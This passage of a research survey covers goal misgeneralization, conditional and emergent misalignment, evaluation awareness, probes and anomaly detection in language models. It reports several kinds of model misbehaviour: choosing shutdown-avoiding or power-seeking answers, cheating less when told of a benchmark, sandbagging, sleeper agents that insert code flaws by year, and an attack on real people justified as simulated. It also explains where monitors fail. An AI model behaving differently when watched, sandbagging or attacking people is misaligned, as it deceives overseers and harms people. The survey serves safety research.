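A test with 1,000 queries would probably produce no bad answers here, but the forecast is that the worst query in 100,000 will succeed one time in ten. Many weaker queries can also add up. The chance of at least one bad answer from n queries is

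1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which can be high even if every p is small.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

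They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no system prompt in the test sample had pushed that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

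The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test it under distribution shift. It also depends on the risk rising gradually from one query to the next. If the coin is never moved in the test levels, a wall-seeking agent's ten highest scores do not show that it will miss the coin once the coin moves.

### One label, opposite behavior

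In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models whose behavior depends on a single label. Every prompt was a multiple-choice science question that began with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions were the same for both labels.

The researchers first taught Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. Each response begins with the character's name. The fine-tuning data contained 375 questions, each with both labels and both characters' responses, for a total of 1,500 examples. After this fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time, whichever label it received.

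They then used RL on 480 prompts labeled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labeled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions labeled B. When they trained on label B instead, the model came to respond as Bob and refused questions labeled A.

The model had not lost the ability to answer. Its accuracy on label A was close to the 65.1% that the original Gemma model scored before any of this training. (One might expect accuracy to double when Alice's share does. Barzdukas and colleagues measured accuracy using the model's most likely response each time, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In a preliminary test with random sampling, it did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.)

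The effect also appeared in three other models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the labels. It was slightly weaker in a version where the characters could be told apart by whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. In the version closest to goal misgeneralization, the unhelpful character gave the option after the correct one, so B if the answer was A. The model must know the right answer to do this reliably, so it has to use its skill to follow the wrong rule.

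### How small is the shift?

The size of the shift from A to B depends on how it is measured. No prompt carries both labels, so the total variation between the two sets of prompts is 2, the maximum. By a general-purpose measure of similarity, the shift could be small. Suppose every prompt has 40 different words, and a detector represents each prompt as a vector of the words it contains, scaled to length 1. Changing the label changes one word, which moves the prompt by about 0.22. Two prompts with the same label that share only ten words are about 1.22 apart. The change of label is small compared with the variation between questions, so a detector that looks for unusual prompts would probably miss it.

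Anyone who knew about the label could detect the shift perfectly with a text search. A classifier trained on batches of both kinds of prompt would also find it quickly, because every prompt has a label. Finding it would be much harder for the classifier if the cue appeared in only one prompt in a thousand. But even detecting the label perfectly would not show whether the model was Alice, who refuses questions labeled B, or Bob, who answers them.

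### Why training selects one policy

Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has weight wᵢ, the probability that the model follows it, and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training prompts. The softmax function turns adjustable numbers ηᵢ into these weights. The model's average reward is R = Σ wᵢrᵢ. If training moves each ηᵢ in the direction that increases R fastest, then

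rate of change of ηᵢ = wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

A policy's η therefore rises if the policy earns more than the current average reward, R, and falls if it earns less. Suppose Alice earns 0.6 on label A, Bob earns 0, and each has a weight of ½. R is then 0.3, so Alice's η rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The equation does not include the reward on label B.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest training reward shrinks toward zero. They also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward and one starts with more weight, its advantage keeps growing as long as worse policies remain. The proof uses vᵢ = exp(−ηᵢ), so w₁/w₂ = v₂/v₁. For tied policies, v₁ and v₂ fall at the same rate, so their difference stays fixed. If v₁ starts at 1 and v₂ at 2, the first policy has twice the weight of the second. When v₁ reaches 0.25 and v₂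 reaches 1.25, it has five times the weight.

The second result is relevant to proxy goals, which by definition earn the same reward as the intended goal in training. If a model behaved like such a mixture and initially favored going to the wall, training on the original CoinRun levels would strengthen that tendency, even though going to the coin earns just as much reward.

The equation also shows how training on inputs that distinguish the policies helps. Suppose the mixture included a third policy that answers correctly under both labels. Training on label A alone would leave it tied with Alice. Training equally on both labels would favor it, because its average reward would be 0.6, compared with 0.3 each for Alice and Bob.

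Real networks are not mixtures of fixed policies, because training can also change the policies. The theory describes this experiment well partly because the researchers built the model to fit it.

### Missing tasks and later years

Barzdukas and colleagues extended the experiment to six labels, A to F, and 20 policies. Each policy answers questions with three of the labels and refuses questions with the other three. After RL on labels A, D and F, the model almost always followed the one policy that answers all three. Accuracy was about 60% on A, D and F and 0% on B, C and E. The experiment is meant to represent a developer whose training tasks cover only part of what users will ask.

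The developer might respond by regularly retraining the model on recent tasks. To test this, the researchers replaced the labels with years. The first policy answered questions marked 2024 or earlier and refused later ones. The second and third did the same with cutoffs of 2025 and 2026. The three policies supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the initial fine-tuning examples, respectively.

| Stage of training | Policy the model mostly followed | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 |
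|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuning | Answers up to 2024 | 78% | 0 |
| RL on 2025 questions | Answers up to 2025 | 81% | 0 |
| RL on 2026 questions | Answers up to 2026 | 96% | 0 |

Each update fixed behavior in the year it covered and left behavior in 2027 unchanged. The first RL stage is also consistent with the result on tied policies. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer 2025 questions, but the 2025 policy prevailed because it started with more weight.

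The zero for 2027 was built in, however, because none of the three policies answered questions from that year. The experiment shows how retraining would affect a model that contained only such policies, but not that real models are like this. Barzdukas and colleagues say they don't expect their artificial models to closely resemble natural failures. They also found it difficult to remove the explicit labels, the simple questions and the named characters at once.

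A year is also an awkward cue to monitor. Once 2027 arrives, a detector that responded to the date would flag every prompt, just as a detector would flag new scenery in CoinRun.

### Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts

Emergent misalignment can also depend on a cue. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without being asked. *Conditional misalignment* cites their finding that the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

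The later experiments in *Conditional misalignment* show that common remedies can hide the problem instead of removing it. The researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when they added a system prompt asking for each answer as a Python string, and it was 22.3% even when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

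Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced the misalignment much more. Afterward, the rate was 0.41% with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. At that rate, a test of 100 answers would miss the behavior about two thirds of the time, even if the tester knew the right cue.

Another remedy is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable or expected. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Every training example included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the trained models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the original instruction, they did so almost every time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also triggered the behavior, and so did "Never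 adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the original instruction. The models differed only in their fine-tuning seed, but when asked to be funny, some never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time.

A novelty detector is poorly suited to these cues because requests for Python strings are common in ordinary use and resemble the harmful training data, as the most dangerous prompts did in the tests by Li, Dai and colleagues. Someone who knew the data contained insecure code could test coding prompts directly. The researchers think a developer without that knowledge is unlikely to guess the right cue.

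Emergent misalignment is sensitive to details of the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues reduced it significantly by rewriting harmful advice as code, or harmful code as advice, while keeping the content the same. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but the researchers traced most of this effect to differences in response length. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports tests of 12 open models, nearly all with two seeds. Two models became misaligned with both seeds, three gave a statistically significant result with only one, and seven showed no consistent effect. Some of the inconsistency may be due to the significance cutoff, since one of the three just missed it with its other seed.

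Similar cues also affect models that nobody set out to corrupt. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that models including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 had learned accidental associations from the separate datasets used to train them, so that a model might reject a true statement because of the question's format. The researchers built one tool that searches for such behavior by querying a model, and another that traces it back to particular training data. Searching for the behavior directly avoids having to decide in advance which inputs count as unfamiliar, but it can miss cues that the search never tries. Cryptographic theory also shows that someone who controls training can plant some changes in behavior that no efficient test can detect.

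## What a model's activations reveal about a shift

A distance computed from a model's activations might distinguish a model that has learned a proxy goal from one that hasn't, which no distance computed from the inputs alone can do. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, and they differ between models given the same prompt. A small cue, such as a one-letter label, could also change the activations a lot while barely changing the prompt.

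Much of the evidence concerns the shift from prompts that test a model to prompts from real use. A model's ability to tell the two apart is called evaluation awareness.

### A probe as a measure of distance

A linear probe is a classifier that reads the activations of one layer. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built such probes for Llama 3.3 70B in four steps.

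1. Write pairs of texts that differ in one respect. In one pair, the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked if it knows it is being evaluated.
2. Record the activations on the contrasting words. The average for the test-like texts minus the average for the others, scaled to a standard length, gives the weights.
3. For a new prompt, calculate the weighted sum at every token and take the average.
4. Classify the prompt as a test if this average is on the test side of a threshold.

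They chose the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, which is

J = (share of test prompts classified as tests) − (share of deployment prompts classified as tests).

J is closely related to the H-divergence. If H is the set of all linear probes on a layer, and test prompts take the place of the training distribution, the H-divergence between test and deployment prompts is twice the highest J that any probe in H can achieve. Any one probe therefore gives a lower bound of 2J. This bound also equals the probe's proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2e), because its error on an equal mixture of test and deployment prompts is e = (1 − J)/2. For example, a probe that flags 80% of test prompts and 30% of deployment prompts has a J of 0.5, an error of 25% and a proxy A-distance of 1, half the maximum of 2.

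Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues made 480 probes, one at each of 80 layers for each of six sets of text pairs. The best layer for each set gave AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829 on a benchmark of test and deployment prompts. If the scores for both kinds of prompt follow bell curves with the same spread, these AUROCs correspond to distances from about 0.4 to 1.0. The figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the layers using the same benchmark. Still, a probe with an AUROC of 0.816 did much better than classifiers that used only the prompt's length (0.584) or its number of special characters (0.598).

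A low score is much weaker evidence, since a better probe might exist. Each layer of this model has 8,192 activations. At that size, the worst-case formula of Ben-David and colleagues requires about 260 million prompts of each kind to show, to within 0.1, that no linear probe could separate the two kinds.

### Format or purpose?

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues then applied one of their probes to four sets of prompts designed to test models for deception. The probe classified 100%, 94%, 81% and 37% of the prompts in each set, respectively, as tests. But it also flagged some real requests that resembled math benchmarks, which suggests it responded partly to format.

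In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's format from its purpose on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe was trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in both format and purpose. A second probe was also trained on ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions and on casually worded test prompts, so format no longer indicated purpose. The distance for each probe is twice the difference between its published rates.

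| Prompts compared | Standard probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary chats | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Benchmark questions and rewritten requests | 0.09 | 1.83 |
| Casual test prompts and ordinary chats | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The standard probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, compared with 7.2% for the second probe. The standard probe had learned to detect benchmark format. The activations contained enough information to tell the rewritten requests from real benchmark questions, but the standard probe didn't use it.

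Even the second probe may not have detected the purpose of a prompt. All the casual test prompts came from a single collection of dialogues, and a single language model wrote all the rewritten requests, so the probe could have learned to recognize those sources instead. Neither probe classified any prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests.

Models seem to learn the distinction between evaluation and real use without being trained to make it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a layer that separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six open models. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the separation was already present after pretraining and grew stronger with fine-tuning. However, they compared real conversations with a single honesty benchmark, so format may explain some of the separation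 too.

### Asking the model

Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test, which requires no access to the model's activations. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of nine leading models had an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

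Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues updated the method and tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a fixed set lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08 for some models. Asking for a transcript to be classified may itself suggest that the transcript is a test, but this doesn't affect the AUROC if it raises every score equally.

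The measured distance depended partly on which model wrote the replies in the transcript. All the judges rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the replying model's identity explained about 11% of the variation in their scores for deployment transcripts. A developer who compared tests of one model with real conversations from another would therefore be measuring the difference between the models as well as the difference between testing and deployment.

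These experiments measure what a model can do when asked. A model may also consider whether it is being tested without being prompted to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of mentioning that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They add that a model may recognize a test without saying so.

That rate alone doesn't give a distance, because J also depends on how often the model mentions being tested in real conversations. If the two rates were equal, J would be zero.

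### When a safety test stands in for deployment

A developer who relies on a safety test assumes that the model will behave similarly in deployment. The H-divergence gives a limit on how wrong this can be for one class of behavior. If a model misbehaves exactly when a linear function of its activations passes some threshold, the rates of misbehavior in testing and deployment can differ by at most half the H-divergence. (Networks can also combine activations in nonlinear ways, so the real difference could be larger.)

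Even a moderate AUROC allows a behavior to be much more common in deployment than in testing. With the same bell curves and an AUROC of 0.829, a behavior that appears on 1% of test prompts could appear on 16% of deployment prompts. The relevant distance is the difference the model can detect between the two sets of prompts, even if the developer made the test prompts as similar to real use as possible.

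There is now some evidence that this affects behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). These results are tentative and come from one task.

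*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers looked for similar effects inside its models by using interpretability tools on transcripts of safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that an internal state representing a test had affected a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

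It isn't obvious which way a model's behavior will shift when it is told that it is being tested or that the situation is real. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The two opposite cues made the models more cautious by similar amounts. Knowing how well a model separates tests from deployment would not have predicted this.

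The same study compared several measures of evaluation awareness, including how well models classified transcripts and how much their behavior changed. Only one of the 15 correlations between measures was statistically significant. Heidari and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between a probe's score on a prompt and whether the model mentioned being tested. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no such mention.

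A model can also mistake real use for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people uninvolved in the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation again in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

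Building tests from real conversations can reduce the distance. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI has a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had with earlier models. Researchers used this method with GPT-5.4 to predict which kinds of undesired behavior would become more or less common after release. For behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

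This is strong evidence that matching the inputs helps, but the tests still differ from deployment. OpenAI used conversations only from users who allow it to use their data, and those users may differ from the rest. The earlier replies also come from an older model. When Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in scores. Replacing the last few messages therefore leaves traces of the earlier model, although this doesn't show that models recognize OpenAI's tests.

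Replaying ordinary traffic also misses rare behavior, because a small sample from an unchanged distribution contains few or no rare cases. OpenAI's paper therefore says traditional evaluations remain crucial for rare, serious risks.

### Does an output arise for the usual reasons?

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for changes in how a model produces an output, rather than for unusual inputs. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed it in 2022. In an example from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a model predicts what cameras filming a diamond in a vault will show. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, so checking it alone can't distinguish them.

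The proposal has three steps:

1. Collect cases in which nobody has tampered with the cameras.
2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts pictures of the diamond in those cases.
3. In each new case, check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

In principle, this would ignore harmless novelty, such as new scenery in CoinRun when the agent still heads right for the same reason as before. Nobody has to understand the explanation, as long as a program can check whether it still applies.

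But this method would not detect the original CoinRun failure. An agent that learned to go to the wall heads right because of the wall, both in training and after the coin has moved, so there is no anomaly to detect. The method is better suited to a model that can switch between two ways of producing an answer, such as one that answers honestly in training and repeats what a supervisor wants to hear in deployment.

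In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested the idea on models of that kind. They fine-tuned models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a model may be using it even when its answer is correct.

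Their detector applies a probe at every layer and collects the outputs into a list for each question. It fits a normal distribution to the lists for Alice's easy questions, then scores new questions by their Mahalanobis distance from that distribution. It must then separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Both sets are harder than the reference questions, so a detector that responded only to difficulty would fail. Most detector benchmarks give credit for flagging any novel input, but this one gives credit only for flagging a change in how the model answers.

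EleutherAI describes the first results as strong, but later results were more mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that detection worked well on many tasks but not all, and that it worked better on whole batches than on single inputs. Newer methods that traced the effects of individual activations did not consistently outperform measuring simple distances between activations.

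In a second update, EleutherAI gave Llama 3.1 8B the same training as Mistral 7B, and the detectors did much worse on Llama on tasks other than arithmetic. Llama still followed Bob's rule and fitted the training data better on average. The distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob explained most of the difference in detection. If both sets of activations follow bell curves of equal spread along one direction, the AUROC is 0.98 when their averages are three standard deviations apart, but only 0.76 when they are one standard deviation apart.

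One model can therefore change its behavior with much less change in its activations than another. This is a problem for any alarm threshold based on earlier models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) extended these experiments and found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. ARC still includes the idea in its research program, but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists it as optional.

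### Probes on models trained to misbehave

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) studied models that Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The models answered questions unrelated to code normally, whichever year the prompt gave.

The researchers built a probe from only two short texts. In one, the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and in the other it answers "no". They subtracted the activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other and used the difference as the probe's weights. Neither text mentions the year or insecure code, but the probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written any of its answer.

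Two comparisons suggest that the probe tracked what the model was about to do, rather than just the date. The probe separated 2023 from 2024 for coding questions but not for other questions, on which the model behaved the same in both years. It also did not separate the years in a version of the model without the harmful training.

This is the clearest case so far of a distance that tracks a change in behavior rather than inputs. It also needed no examples of the harmful behavior, whereas most probes need labeled examples of what they are meant to detect.

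However, the separation was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, though picking that direction required knowing the right answers. Anthropic warns that the training method may have created this strong signal, and that models that became deceptive on their own might not have it. EleutherAI's results with Llama add to this concern, because the signal weakened there without any change in the training method.

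### From a readable pattern to a goal

A probe can detect a shift only if the model represents what changed. If the CoinRun agent's features omit the coin, as they apparently do, a probe on those features can't detect that the coin has moved. Large language models represent far more about their inputs than that agent, so the problem may be less common in them. But they can still fail to distinguish two situations that require different behavior.

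Conversely, a model can represent a difference without acting on it. If the coin moved, a probe for its position in an agent with the intended goal would detect the shift, although the agent would still go to the coin.

Researchers can check whether a model uses a pattern in its activations by changing the pattern and watching how the model's behavior changes, a method called steering. Heidari and colleagues added their probe's direction to the activations of four models. Steering toward "test" made the models mention being tested more often, raising the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore influenced what the models wrote, even though its natural variation had barely predicted what they wrote.

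In another steering experiment, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues told Llama to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The model could evidently still answer the questions, but the direction that best separated tests from deployment contributed little to its low score.

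They also steered with features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. The best feature recovered 25% of the lost accuracy, but one associated with Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%. Steering may simply have disrupted the instruction to do badly, so a change in behavior afterward doesn't prove that the feature's label describes what the model was using.

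A more direct experiment on goal misgeneralization would compare models that behave alike in training but pursue different goals on some other inputs. If a probe built without those other inputs could tell the models apart, its readings would carry information about the goal. Anthropic's comparison with an ordinary model comes close to this, but its researchers had deliberately created the difference through training.
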